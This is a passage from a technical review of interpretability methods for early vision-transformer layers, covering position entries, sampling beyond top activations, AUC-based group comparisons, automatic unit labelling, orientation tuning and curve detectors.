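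In early layers, these entries tended to respond to particular rows, columns or patches. In deeper layers, their maps were more diffuse. Together they covered the whole image. However, the search may have missed the sharpest position detectors, because an entry that is active at exactly one patch position in every image scores only 0.03 under the formula, or just under 0.05 with logarithms to base 2, which is below the threshold.

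Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, found similar entries in four other ViT-B models that add position embeddings to the tokens. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream entering block 3 (their block 2) and looked for the entries most selective for a row or a column. In a supervised ViT-B, this gave 20 of the 3,840 entries, ten for rows and ten for columns. In each group, nine entries responded to a band of one or two neighbouring rows or columns, and the bands covered the grid in order.

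The network uses these entries. When Mannes and colleagues swapped the entries' values between patches without changing the image, ImageNet accuracy fell by 24 to 31 percentage points. In the supervised model, setting the entries to zero reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at reading a patch's exact position from 99.7 to 22.9 per cent, while removing equally many random entries left it at 99.1. The entries do not hold all the position information, though. When the researchers added back the part of the signal that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, the classifier's accuracy recovered to between 57 and 93 per cent across the four models.

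Many newer models, including DINOv3, instead use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each head's queries and keys by angles that depend on the patch's row and column, and add nothing to the tokens. Mannes and colleagues report no comparable position entries in four such models, although they consider autoencoders unreliable there because reconstruction alone can distort the spatial structure. By block 4 of these models, a linear classifier could identify the row and column of patches at the image border with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy, but with only 14 to 56 per cent accuracy in the interior. The models' average activation maps are therefore worth checking for border effects, even if the maps contain no neat rows and columns.

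### Beyond the strongest responses

The top 20 patches out of 9.8 million represent only the top 0.0002 per cent of responses, and they can be unrepresentative even for a filter, the simplest unit. Doubling a patch's contrast doubles the filter's output, so a high-contrast patch that matches the filter poorly can outrank a low-contrast patch that matches it well. For example, a patch with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the filter and a norm of 4 gives an output of 1.2 times the filter's norm, while a patch with a cosine similarity of 0.9 and a norm of 1 gives only 0.9 times. Black print on white paper may therefore appear among the top patches of many different filters. Layer normalisation reduces this effect for later units.

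With a polysemantic unit, the top patches can leave out most of what it responds to. Imagine a unit with these responses:

| Response | Number of patches | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 1,000 | Fine stripes |
| 4 to 6 | 100,000 | Grass |
| Below 1 | 9,699,000 | Everything else |

Grass patches produce 99 per cent of the unit's responses above 4, but the top 20 patches all show stripes, so a viewer would call the unit a stripe detector. If responses average 5 for grass and 9 for stripes, grass also accounts for 98 per cent of the unit's total response to the two.

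Sampling patches from several response levels fixes this. The program divides the range from 0 to 10 into five bands of equal width and draws a few patches at random from each. The top band shows stripes, the middle band shows grass, and the lowest band shows unrelated patches. The figure should give the number of patches in each band, or viewers will think that stripes and grass are equally common. Bands with equal numbers of patches would not work, because 99 per cent of patches have responses below 1 and would fill nearly every band. The program could instead draw patches with probability proportional to their response, which shows what the unit mostly responds to but may miss the rare stripes.

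The same samples also help interpret a unit with a single meaning. If the top patches are pure red and the middle band contains orange and pink ones, the unit responds to a broad range of reds. If the middle band contains red patches partly covered by something else, the response may depend on the amount of red instead. The top patches look the same in both cases. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* shows only the strongest responses, so its labels for early entries may not hold for weaker ones.

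Sampling by level does not reveal the corners that the L-shaped entry misses. A corner split between patches gives no response, so it falls into the lowest band with millions of patches that contain no corner, and a random draw is unlikely to include one. A better way to find these failures is to shift the images with the strongest responses by a few pixels and run them through the network again, so that the grid cuts through corners that previously fitted inside a patch.

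## Comparing responses across groups of images

Top-activating patches show what drives a unit most strongly, and a researcher can look for what they have in common. A researcher can also start with groups of images that share a property, such as containing an elephant, and measure whether the unit responds differently to each group. This second method is the way to test claims about object types, such as Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that each patch-embedding filter is responsible for a set of them. According to them, filter 714 of their ViT responds to fish and elephants of various sizes but not to dogs or cats, while filter 732 responds to dogs and cats.

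### The case for object-selective filters

The argument is better than it first looks. A ViT filter has 768 weights, so it can represent a more elaborate pattern than a small convolutional filter can, such as wrinkled skin instead of a short edge. Training adjusts all of these weights to help classify every type of object. A filter can be useful without recognising elephants, as long as its outputs for elephants tend to differ from those for dogs. Because these tendencies can vary between filters, the 768 outputs together could identify an object even if each is only a weak clue.

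The size of the filters and the training objective make such tendencies possible but do not show that they exist. The evidence for them is a figure showing views of two chosen filters for a few chosen photographs. An elephant can look bright in such a view even when the filter's output is zero.

Choosing the filters afterwards is also a problem because some will show the pattern by chance. If each of the four animals were equally likely to look bright or dim in a filter's output, one filter in 16 would show bright elephants and fish with dim dogs and cats. That is 48 of the 768 filters, and another 48 would show the opposite pattern.

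The idea that filters complement one another also supports less than it seems to, because the patch embedding is linear. If a later layer computes the object type as a weighted sum of a token's channels, the result is, apart from constants, the output of one more filter on the pixels. A linear classifier that uses all 768 filter outputs can therefore separate elephant patches from dog patches no better than one that uses the raw pixels. Later nonlinear layers can do more, but then the object type emerges in those layers. Nguyen and colleagues' clustering measurements fit this, since tokens from the same object grouped together more clearly at higher layers.

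### Moving or enlarging the object

An object detector should respond to an elephant wherever it stands and however large it appears. A linear filter can't do this. Take a grating, a pattern of regular light and dark stripes, with a period of 16 pixels. Moving it sideways by 8 pixels swaps light and dark:

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(u+8)}{16}\right) = -\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi u}{16}\right).$$

Shifting the stripes by half a period changes the filter's output from r to −r. Changing their size can remove the response altogether. A filter made of stripes with a period of 8 pixels gives an output of exactly zero for stripes with a period of 16 pixels, whatever their position, because the positive and negative products cancel over the patch. An animal whose stripes match this filter would no longer activate it when photographed at twice the size.

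What remains when we average over positions is easy to calculate. Let $F_c$ be the sum of the filter's weights for colour c, and let $\bar{x}_c$ be the average value of that colour in the image. Slide the image over the patch grid through every possible alignment, with pixels that leave on one side re-entering on the other. Each weight then meets each pixel of its colour equally often, so the average output is

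$$\bar{y} = F_R\,\bar{x}_R + F_G\,\bar{x}_G + F_B\,\bar{x}_B.$$

The average response across alignments therefore depends only on the image's average colour. The fixed grid of 196 patches samples these alignments, so its average will usually be close to this value. If elephants in a collection are mostly grey and dogs mostly brown, many filters will have different average outputs for the two groups, even if none of them contains anything elephant-like.

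The variance of the outputs contains more information than their average, but none about the outlines of objects. It depends only on how pairs of pixels vary together at each distance and direction, which reflects contrast and texture. A program can check this by breaking a photograph of an elephant into a sum of waves and shifting each wave by a random amount, using the same shift for all three colours. The elephant disappears, but the average and variance over all alignments stay exactly the same.

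The outputs of filter 714 may well differ between images of elephants and images of dogs, but it is unclear whether they would still differ if both groups had the same colours, contrast and textures.

### How to run a fair comparison

The comparison should use the filter's signed output at each patch. Outputs from the same photograph resemble each other, so the program should reduce each image's 196 patch values to one number before any statistical test. Treating the patches as independent would turn 100 photographs into 19,600 observations and could make the estimated error up to 14 times too small. That number can be the average over patches, but the average mostly measures colour. The highest value, lowest value and standard deviation can reveal other differences.

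A separation measure then compares the two groups. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. If $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the values for elephants and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ those for dogs, it is the share of elephant–dog pairs in which the elephant has the higher value:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\,[\,b_j < a_i\,].$$

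The AUC is 1 when a filter's outputs separate the two groups of images perfectly, and about 0.5 when the outputs are unrelated to the group. An AUC of 0.1 is as informative as one of 0.9, because it means that the filter reliably produces lower outputs for images of elephants.

The AUC also leads directly to a significance test, the Mann–Whitney test. If the filter does not distinguish the groups, the AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

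$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}.$$

With 1,000 images in each group, σ is 0.013, so an AUC of 0.53 is significant at the 5 per cent level. But a filter with that AUC responds more strongly to the elephant image in only 53 of 100 pairs, which is too few to count as detecting elephants. The size of the AUC therefore matters as much as the p-value.

Testing all 768 filters at the 5 per cent level produces about 38 false positives even if no filter distinguishes the groups. With four summaries per filter, the number rises to about 154. One remedy is to shuffle the group names among the images 1,000 times, each time recomputing every AUC and recording the one furthest from 0.5. The researcher then accepts only filters whose real AUC is further from 0.5 than 95 per cent of the recorded values. This works even when filters are correlated.

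Searching over groups causes the same problem as searching over filters. Bykov and colleagues search 1,000 ImageNet classes and 473 broader categories for the label whose images a given unit best separates from other images. For one unit near the output of ViT-B/16, a poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while the labels found by the search had p-values below 0.005. But among 1,473 labels unrelated to a unit, about seven would have p-values below 0.005 by chance. The best label should therefore be tested on images that weren't used in the search.

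*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) collects new images for each proposed label from a web search, uses 80 per cent of them to confirm the label and keeps the rest for the statistical test. One neuron labelled "crosswalk" was active for 88.7 per cent of the crosswalk images but also for 28.9 per cent of the images collected for other labels. If one photograph in 100 contained a crosswalk, only about 3 per cent of the photographs that activated this neuron would show one.

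Such false alarms are common. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), 32 of 64 neurons passed a confirmation test that required them to be active for at least 80 per cent of their target images, and 29 of these also responded significantly differently to target images than to others. A neuron labelled "snowy mountain" was active for 95 per cent of its target images but also for 53 per cent of the others.

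*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared several selectivity measures on convolutional networks and found that some, including precision, gave misleadingly high values. Precision is the share of strongly activating images that belong to the group. Suppose 60 images activate a unit above a threshold and 57 of them show dogs. Precision is 95 per cent, but if the collection contains 1,000 dog images, the unit has missed 943. The most selective units in that study missed many objects, raised many false alarms, or both.

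Matching the groups on colour and contrast rules out the simplest alternative explanations. For each elephant photograph, a program can find a dog photograph with nearly the same average red, green and blue values and nearly the same contrast, then discard photographs without a match. If the AUC falls to 0.5, the filter's stronger response to the elephant photographs was due to their colour or contrast. Backgrounds need a separate check, which compares patches on the animals with patches outside them. If both sets of patches separate the groups equally well, the filter may be responding to backgrounds such as dry grass and carpet.

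The whole procedure should then be repeated with the same controls as a filter view, which are random filters and shuffled filters. Shuffling weights within each colour channel leaves $F_R$, $F_G$ and $F_B$ unchanged, so the average output over all alignments also stays the same. Any advantage the trained filter has over its shuffled version must therefore come from the arrangement of its weights. Random mixtures of trained filters provide another baseline. If they separate elephants from dogs as often as single filters do, channel 714's ability to separate them is not special.

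Nguyen and colleagues report no such statistics for filters 714 and 732. Their pictures don't show whether either filter has a preference at all, and the algebra shows that neither could respond consistently to an object's shape across positions and sizes.

### Automatic labels from block to block

Later studies compare far more groups and find mostly simple content in early layers. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled units in all 12 blocks of four ViTs with the same architecture: a supervised ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. The units were the 768 outputs of each feed-forward layer, which are closer to channels than to MLP neurons.

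Their method, CLIP-Dissect, chooses a word for each unit with the help of a separate CLIP model. CLIP first scores how well each of 20,000 common English words matches each of 113,305 images. The program records the unit's response to every image and gives word c the score

$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \log \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(c \mid B)\,] - \lambda \log p(c),$$

where B is the set of images that activate the unit most. The first term is high when CLIP matches the word with those images. The second lowers the score of words that match most images anyway, and λ sets how strongly. The word with the highest score becomes the label.

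Colours were the main category in the first layer of all four models and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were prominent in early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated later layers. Early layers had fewer than 100 different labels each, about half as many as late ones. In the first layer of the supervised ViT, 19 units had the label "green", roughly 6 per cent of those with an accepted label.

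Colour words are too few for their number alone to favour them. Of the 1,450 words that became accepted labels somewhere in the study, 45 are colours and 74 are textures or materials, so a random choice would give a colour 3 per cent of the time and a colour, texture or material 8 per cent of the time. But the vocabulary does limit the possible answers. Single words such as "dotted" and "woven" can describe some patterns, while no common word means "dark on the left and light on the right" or "an edge at 30 degrees". A unit that responds to such an edge either receives the nearest available word or fails the acceptance threshold.

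The study has no category for lines or edges. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* labelled dictionary entries by hand and found many lines, as well as colours, in early layers. The study's colour finding is therefore better supported than any conclusion that early layers contain few edge detectors.

The acceptance rule limits the result further. Dorszewski and colleagues kept a label if its score exceeded the average score in its layer. This left about 310 to 330 of the 768 units per layer, so the category shares describe fewer than half of the units. A layer with poor labels would keep about as many as a layer with good ones, so similar counts in early and late layers are not evidence that both are equally interpretable. The researchers acknowledge that their rule can hide differences in label quality between layers.

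Using one response per image may also favour colours. CLIP-Dissect needs a single value for each image, but each unit has a value at every token. If it averages over patches, a plain green image can outrank a photograph with one strongly activating patch. Dorszewski and colleagues also measured the visual complexity of the five images that activated each unit most. Complexity rose with depth in every model except DINOv2, where it peaked in the middle layers, dipped, and then rose again. How the response for each image is calculated could affect this measure as well.

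The labels for ResNet50, a convolutional network, show a similar progression from colours to objects. This agrees with older work on convolutional networks, but the same labelling method produced both the ViT and ResNet50 results. Labelling a ViT with random weights would show how many colour labels arise without training, since random filters also respond to average colour.

### Testing whether a label predicts responses

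A label is more convincing if it predicts a unit's responses to new images. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) turn each label into a prompt for an image generator, run the generated images through the network and use the AUC to measure how well the unit's activations separate them from ordinary photographs. They first checked the method on ViT-B/16 output units, whose correct labels are known because each unit stands for one class. The correct labels had an average AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.49 for random labels.

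For 50 units in the second-to-last layer of the same model, CLIP-Dissect's labels had an average AUC of 0.78, its lowest result across six networks. Labels from Bykov and colleagues' method averaged 0.89, but that method may have an advantage because it chooses labels by AUC. Labels from a third method, MILAN, averaged 0.53, close to chance.

Kopf and colleagues tested several labelling methods on ResNet18, a convolutional network, and found that scores generally fell towards the early layers. This is a reason to be careful with labels for early ViT layers, but the test also becomes less reliable in early layers. An image generator can draw a violin more easily than "white areas", and a picture generated for a colour word may contain objects that affect the response. A low score can therefore come from a bad label or from images that do not fit the label.

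*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) adds a test on held-out real photographs. It measures how closely a unit's response follows the presence of the labelled content, as estimated by SigLIP, another model that matches images with text. This test avoids generated images but still depends on SigLIP's ability to recognise the content.

### Colour warmth and edge density in whole layers

Images can also be grouped without words, by properties that a program measures directly. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, measured three properties of 2,000 ImageNet images: the share of pixels on edges, the strength of red relative to blue (colour warmth), and the variation in local intensity changes (texture). For each property, they took the 100 images with the highest values, 100 from the middle and the 100 with the lowest, giving nine groups.

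They then found each image's 10 nearest neighbours in a layer, meaning the 10 images with the most similar vectors, and counted how many shared at least one group with it. In early layers the share was over 48 per cent in all four models tested, which included a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and a convolutional network, compared with 15.2 per cent for randomly arranged images. In later layers the share fell considerably in the supervised ViT but stayed high in DINOv2. When they analysed the properties separately, colour was important to the arrangement in every model.

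This is good evidence that early layers represent these properties prominently, but it doesn't show which units do so. The similarity measure for neighbours is the cosine between two vectors, which avoids the problem of arbitrary axes because it stays the same when the whole layer is rotated. A layer with one channel for colour warmth can therefore give exactly the same neighbours as a layer that spreads the same information over all its channels.

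The random arrangement is also a weak baseline for a claim about learning. Images with warm colours have similar pixel values, so neighbours in pixel space may share a group more than 15.2 per cent of the time. Repeating the measurement on raw pixels and on an untrained ViT would show how much of the 48 per cent comes from training.

### One unit, several apparent meanings

The result of any group comparison depends on which images are in the collection. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed a similar dependence in a language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT and looked at the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 units. On questions from the website Quora, unit 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia sentences, it seemed to respond to historical events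 or opening dates, and in novels its top sentences described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. On average, a unit showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-sentence lists for single units, 82 per cent of those for random directions, which mix all the units, and 14 per cent of the lists of randomly chosen sentences. The patterns in the top lists were therefore real, but they did not show that single units were special. The units were coordinates of BERT's final token vectors, so one would expect this result if the axes are arbitrary. The study also found some consistent directions, along which particular words became steadily more or less frequent in all four sources.

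A linear filter can appear to respond to different content in different image collections even when the network hasn't changed. What its high-output patches contain depends on both the filter's weights and the covariance of the patches, which varies between collections. Suppose a filter gives equal weight to greenness and vertical stripes. In landscape photographs, greenness might have a variance of 4 and stripes a variance of 1, so patches with a high output would be mainly green. In street photographs, the variances might be reversed, so patches with the same output would mainly contain stripes. A viewer who saw only one collection would identify only one of the two features the filter measures.

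Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found a similar result in vision. They labelled each of 123 units in a convolutional scene classifier twice, once using photographs from ADE20k and once using photographs from Pascal. Each label was the object whose outline best overlapped the unit's activation map. For 60 of the units, the two labels were very different.

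| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant | Potted plant |
| 435 | Runway | Airplane |
| 239 | Pool table | Horse |
| 257 | Tent | Bus |
| 384 | Washer | Bicycle |

Some of these pairs are close in meaning or, like runways and airplanes, often appear together, but a pool table and a horse have neither connection. Polysemantic units could explain the mismatch, but when Ramaswamy and colleagues checked the label from one collection on the other, its overlap was usually too low to count. They suspect the cause is a difference in content between the collections, since dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images.

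Both collections had labels only for objects and their parts, so a unit that responded to green could at best be labelled "plant". Nguyen and colleagues' comparison has the same limitation because its only groups are elephants, fish, dogs and cats. A preference for grey or for smooth texture can therefore appear only as a preference for certain animals. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend images that resemble the network's training data, which makes a label relevant to normal use. Repeating the comparison on a second collection that shows the same animals in different colours and surroundings would show whether the unit still prefers those animals.

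## Probing units with controlled patterns

With drawn images, the experimenter decides exactly how they differ, whereas even carefully matched groups of photographs can differ in ways that nobody measured. Ottlik ran a small test with drawn images on one MLP neuron in block 1 of DeiT-S/16. The image he had synthesised for the neuron contained both blue and a brownish-yellow background pattern, so it was unclear which of the two drove it. He listed five values for the neuron at the seventh patch of the top row, ranging from −2.46 to 2.47. They seemed to show that the neuron responded more strongly to blue.

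GELU never returns a value below about −0.17, so these values must be the neuron's inputs before GELU. The gap between −1.59 and −2.46 makes little difference to later layers, because GELU turns these inputs into −0.09 and −0.02.

Ottlik called the tests naive and wanted more rigorous ones. A blue area and a brownish-yellow pattern differ in texture as well as colour, and perhaps in brightness. Four images of equal average brightness would separate colour from texture: plain blue, plain brownish yellow, the pattern in shades of blue, and the same pattern in shades of brownish yellow. Colour matters if both blue images give higher values than both yellow ones, and texture matters if both plain images give higher values than both patterned ones.

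The next step is to vary only the hue, in small increments, and plot the response. The result is a tuning curve, a standard tool in neuroscience. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, an article on units in a convolutional network, recommends using tuning curves for artificial networks too. A tuning curve can disprove a hypothesis suggested by a synthesised image or top-activating patches. For example, if the hypothesis is that a neuron responds to blue, the curve might peak at green or stay flat.

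### Gratings at 36 orientations

Mohan and colleagues measured tuning to orientation in their IRIS study of August 2026. Their test images were gratings, smooth light and dark stripes that fade out away from a centre:

$$G = e^{-(u^2+v^2)/(2\sigma^2)}\,\cos(\phi + 2\pi f u).$$

Here u and v are the distances from the centre across and along the stripes, so both directions rotate with the orientation θ. The spatial frequency f is the number of light–dark cycles per image, the phase φ shifts the stripes sideways, and σ sets the size of the visible area. Mohan and colleagues used 720 images of equal contrast, combining 36 orientations in steps of 5 degrees, 4 phases and 5 spatial frequencies.

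The stripes are coarse, with a maximum frequency of 0.75 × P/2 cycles per image, where P is the side of a patch in pixels. For 16-pixel patches, that is 6 cycles, so each cycle covers about 37 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. A single patch then contains less than half a cycle and looks like an edge or a gradual change in brightness. A unit tuned to fine stripes within a patch may hardly respond to any of the 720 images.

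Mohan and colleagues mainly studied sparse-autoencoder entries, with channels as a comparison. They trained a separate dictionary of 2,048 entries for each block they tested, using the tokens of only 256 photographs. They first rotated each photograph by a random angle so that the dictionary would not favour the orientations that are most common in photographs. They used MLP neurons only to follow one model through its training.

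For each unit and grating, they averaged the response over all patches. They then took the root mean square over the four phases, so that the result would depend less on where the stripes lay. Finally, they kept the spatial frequency at which the unit was most selective for orientation.

### The orientation selectivity index

To score a tuning curve, Mohan and colleagues subtract its lowest value from every response and compute

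$$\mathrm{OSI} = \frac{\left|\sum_k \tilde{r}_k\, e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k \tilde{r}_k}, \qquad \tilde{r}_k = r_k - \min_j r_j.$$

Each term of the sum in the numerator is an arrow whose length is the response at orientation $\theta_k$. The arrow points at $2\theta_k$ because stripes look the same after a 180-degree turn. If a unit responds almost equally at all orientations, the arrows mostly cancel. If it responds at only one orientation, nothing cancels and the index is 1.

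Suppose a unit's responses at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees are 4, 2, 0 and 2. The lowest response is already 0. The arrows point at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The two arrows of length 2 cancel, which leaves an arrow of length 4. The lengths add up to 8, so the index is 4/8 = 0.5.

| Responses at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° | Index | Range as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 4, 2, 0, 2 | 0.5 | 100% |
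| 100, 98, 96, 98 | 0.5 | 4% |
| 4, 0, 4, 0 | 0 | 100% |

The third unit hardly changes with orientation, yet it scores the same as the second because subtracting 96 turns its responses into 4, 2, 0 and 2. Without the subtraction, its index would be 4/392, or about 0.01. A report of the index should therefore also give the size of the modulation, such as the difference between the highest and lowest response as a share of the highest. The paper explains the subtraction by noting that activations can be negative, but a root mean square is never negative, so here the subtraction only removes the baseline.

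The last row shows the opposite error. A unit that responds to horizontal and vertical stripes, and not to stripes at angles in between, is strongly tuned but scores 0. Such a unit could help detect right-angled corners or grids.

Taking the root mean square also discards the sign. If a channel stays at 0 for most orientations and drops to −3 for vertical stripes at every phase, its curve shows a peak of 3 at vertical. Counting a drop as a response is reasonable for a channel, but the curve alone does not show whether the stripes raised or lowered the channel's activation.

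### What passing the permutation test means

A unit can get a fairly high index by chance, especially when the researcher picks the best of five frequencies. To allow for this, Mohan and colleagues shuffle the orientation labels on all five curves, recompute the index for each and keep the highest. They repeat this many times. To get the p-value, they count the shuffled results at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. A unit counts as selective if its p-value is below 0.05. The orientation recruitment score is the share of units that are selective.

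The test accounts well for the choice of frequency, but not for tiny modulations. Scaling a tuning curve or adding a constant to it changes neither the real index nor the shuffled ones. A unit whose response varies by 0.01 per cent therefore gets the same p-value as a strongly modulated unit whose curve has the same shape.

The test also compares each curve with shuffled versions of itself, which are unrealistic alternatives. Gratings 5 degrees apart look almost the same, so most units respond to them almost equally, even in a network with random weights. Real tuning curves are therefore usually smooth, while shuffled ones are jagged. A smooth curve with one broad hump easily outscores its shuffled versions, whether or not training contributed to the hump. For a claim about learning, the recruitment score of an untrained network is a better baseline than the 5 per cent expected by chance.

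### What averaging over patches hides

Averaging over patches affects the three kinds of unit differently. A patch-embedding filter's average output mostly reflects the average colour of the image, which for a grating is close to neutral grey at every orientation. A filter that detects vertical edges perfectly can therefore have nearly the same average output for all 36 orientations. For example, its outputs at neighbouring patches might be 3, −3, 3 and −3, which average to 0. Taking the root mean square over phases doesn't prevent this cancellation, because the outputs have already been averaged over patches.

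Channels in early blocks still contain the filter outputs, so they have the same problem. Subtracting the minimum can make it worse by stretching the small remaining variation into a full tuning curve. Squaring the response at each patch before averaging would keep the information.

MLP neurons and the entries of this kind of autoencoder have few or no negative values, so their responses do not cancel this way. But a neuron that prefers vertical stripes in the left half of the image and horizontal ones in the right half would still have a nearly flat average. Activation maps for a few of the gratings would reveal these preferences.

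### Orientation tuning by depth and training method

Mohan and colleagues compared 24-block "Large" models from several training methods. They measured nine depths per model, but only blocks 1 and 3 are early layers, so the study gives a coarse picture of that part of the network.

The share of selective dictionary entries was generally highest in the earlier part of the network. MAE kept the most selective entries in deep blocks. AIMv2, which learns to predict the next part of a sequence of image patches and text, lost them earliest. DINOv3 had more selective entries than DINOv2, but DINOv3's were more broadly tuned.

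To measure sharpness, they fitted a bell-shaped curve to each selective unit,

$$r(\theta) = b + A\exp\!\big(\kappa[\cos 2(\theta - \theta_{\text{pref}}) - 1]\big),$$

and computed how far the grating has to turn from the preferred orientation $\theta_{\text{pref}}$ before the response above the floor b falls to half. This half-width was typically 15 to 40 degrees, a range they describe as similar to that of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process vision. A plain cosine curve, the smoothest kind with a single peak, has a half-width of 45 degrees. Units at the upper end of the range are therefore only slightly sharper than the broadest tuning one would expect, while those at 15 degrees are clearly selective. Like the index, the half-width does not depend on the size of the modulation.

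A second measure, representational similarity, uses the whole layer. For each pair of gratings, it takes the difference between their averaged token vectors, then correlates these differences with the differences in orientation. The score does not depend on the choice of axes. In most models it rose and then fell with depth. It stayed high until about block 15 in the DINO models but had collapsed by block 3 in AIMv2, while in MAE it was still rising at the last block.

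Layers with a low score still contain information about the gratings' orientation. In every model and layer tested, a linear model could recover the orientation from the averaged vectors with over 95 per cent of the variance explained. The score may be low because other properties of the gratings, such as their frequency, account for more of the differences between vectors.

Mohan and colleagues conclude that the training method matters more than the data or the architecture. Their best control compares three models trained to match images with text, two of which differ only in their training data. The other methods have no such control, and their models differ in training data as well as objective. Architecture also had some effect. Models of different sizes from the same family had nearly the same similarity scores at the same relative depth, except in AIMv2, whose larger versions are wider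 but no deeper.

### Neurons during training

Mohan and colleagues tested MLP neurons in the published training checkpoints of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, an open reproduction of CLIP with 32 blocks, and in an untrained copy. The early layers were the most selective and reached their final selectivity very early in training. By the end of training, early and middle layers had more selective neurons than the untrained network, while deep layers had gradually lost some of theirs.

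This is better evidence of learning than the comparison between finished models, because it has an untrained baseline and units with a privileged basis. However, it covers only one model. One of the three quantities plotted over training is also redundant, because the circular variance is 1 minus the selectivity index.

The researchers suggest that each layer could be frozen during training once its orientation tuning has settled, which would save computation. They have not tested this, and a layer could still be learning about colour or texture when its orientation tuning stops changing.

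### Curve features

Measuring orientation tuning with straight stripes cannot show whether a unit prefers curves. Researchers tested for this using a method first developed on InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in an early layer of that model that seemed to respond to curves in different directions. Many of the photographs that most activated one of them, neuron 379, showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. Simple drawn curves settled the question, because the best ones raised the responses of curve neurons as much as 24 standard deviations above their average for photographs, with no clock in the image.

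Heat maps of responses to drawn curves of varying orientation and radius showed that the neurons responded to a wide range of radii but only a limited range of orientations. Changing the colour and fill made little difference. The maps also contained thin streaks where a barely visible change in the drawn curve shifted the response by several standard deviations, so a tuning curve with widely spaced test points can miss sharp peaks and dips.

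Cammarata and colleagues tested whether these neurons responded to any shape with a suitably oriented edge. They drew angles made of two straight lines, then rounded them step by step into curves. The neurons responded to an angle when one of its lines ran in the right direction, but the response grew as the corner became rounder. This supports the label "curve detector" much better than a test with curves alone would.

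*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies a simpler version to dictionary entries in an early layer of ViT-B/16. The researchers drew images with a curve in every patch and varied its angle and curvature. For each angle, they took the entry's highest response over all patches and curvatures. Each curve entry responded around one angle, and together the entries covered the full circle. The paper places them in the "second layer", but it numbers layers from 0, so this could mean L1 or L2.

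Taking the maximum avoids the cancellation that averaging can cause, but it also loses information. An entry that responds to one exact curvature can have the same tuning curve as one that responds to every curvature. An entry that responds only in the top row of the image can look the same as one that responds everywhere. Each curve lies inside a patch, so the test also does not show what happens when the patch grid cuts a curve in two, which is where the L-shaped corner entry fails.

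The ViT result therefore supports tuning to angle, but not the broader tolerance to changes in radius and colour that the InceptionV1 experiments showed. Testing the ViT entries on corners that gradually become round would be a useful next step, since the evidence that these entries prefer curves to well-placed edges comes mainly from their top-activating patches.

The study also traced how one upward-bulging curve entry in L3 gets its input. Colour-contrast entries in L0 contributed to a line entry in L1, line entries contributed to a curve entry in L2, and both lines and curves contributed to the L3 entry. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in a similar order. The study estimated these links from gradients and averaged each entry over all patches. The result therefore does not show whether the lines that form a curve lie in the same patch or in neighbouring ones.

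The individual curve neurons in InceptionV1 did not cover every curve direction. Cammarata and colleagues found that neurons responding to curves in two different directions partly filled some of the gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same network, repeated the test with drawn curves and found entries tuned to several of the missing directions. One two-direction neuron split mainly into two single-curve entries and one that still responded to both directions. When Gorton strengthened the penalty on active entries, the two-direction entry's peak response fell and the single-curve entries' peak responses rose.

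Gorton presents these results as early examples rather than a systematic survey, but they still affect the comparison between architectures. The ViT's complete circle came from dictionary entries, while InceptionV1's incomplete circle came from neurons, so the difference may be due to the choice of unit rather than the network.

### Edges learned without photographs

*Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (January 2026) bears on whether early layers need photographs to become sensitive to edges. It describes small ViTs with 4 to 6 blocks, trained on up to 160,000 images of simulated retinal waves. Retinal waves are bursts of activity that spread across the retina before birth. Each network learned to give similar vectors to images from the same 300 milliseconds and different vectors to images from other times.

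The test images were random black and white bars at ten orientations from 0 to 90 degrees. The researchers averaged each layer's vectors over patches and computed the similarity between every pair of orientations. They then correlated these similarities with an ideal pattern in which similarity halves with every 10 degrees of difference (0.5 at 10 degrees, 0.25 at 20 degrees). They left out the comparison of each orientation with itself because including it would have inflated the correlation.

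In untrained networks, no layer matched the ideal pattern. After training, the early layers matched it well in all three network sizes, and the match improved with the number of training images. The untrained baseline shows that neither the test images nor the architecture alone produced the result.

When the researchers scrambled the order of the images, edge sensitivity did not develop, so they conclude that it requires smooth change over time. But scrambling may also have removed most of what the network could learn, since images from unrelated moments have little in common. A stronger control would keep the image pairs informative without using time, for example by pairing two crops of one image.

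Like the representational similarity score in IRIS, this measure describes a whole layer rather than single channels. The study provides good evidence that early layers can learn to represent orientation from very simple input, but it does not identify any edge-detecting units.

### Untested properties and natural surroundings

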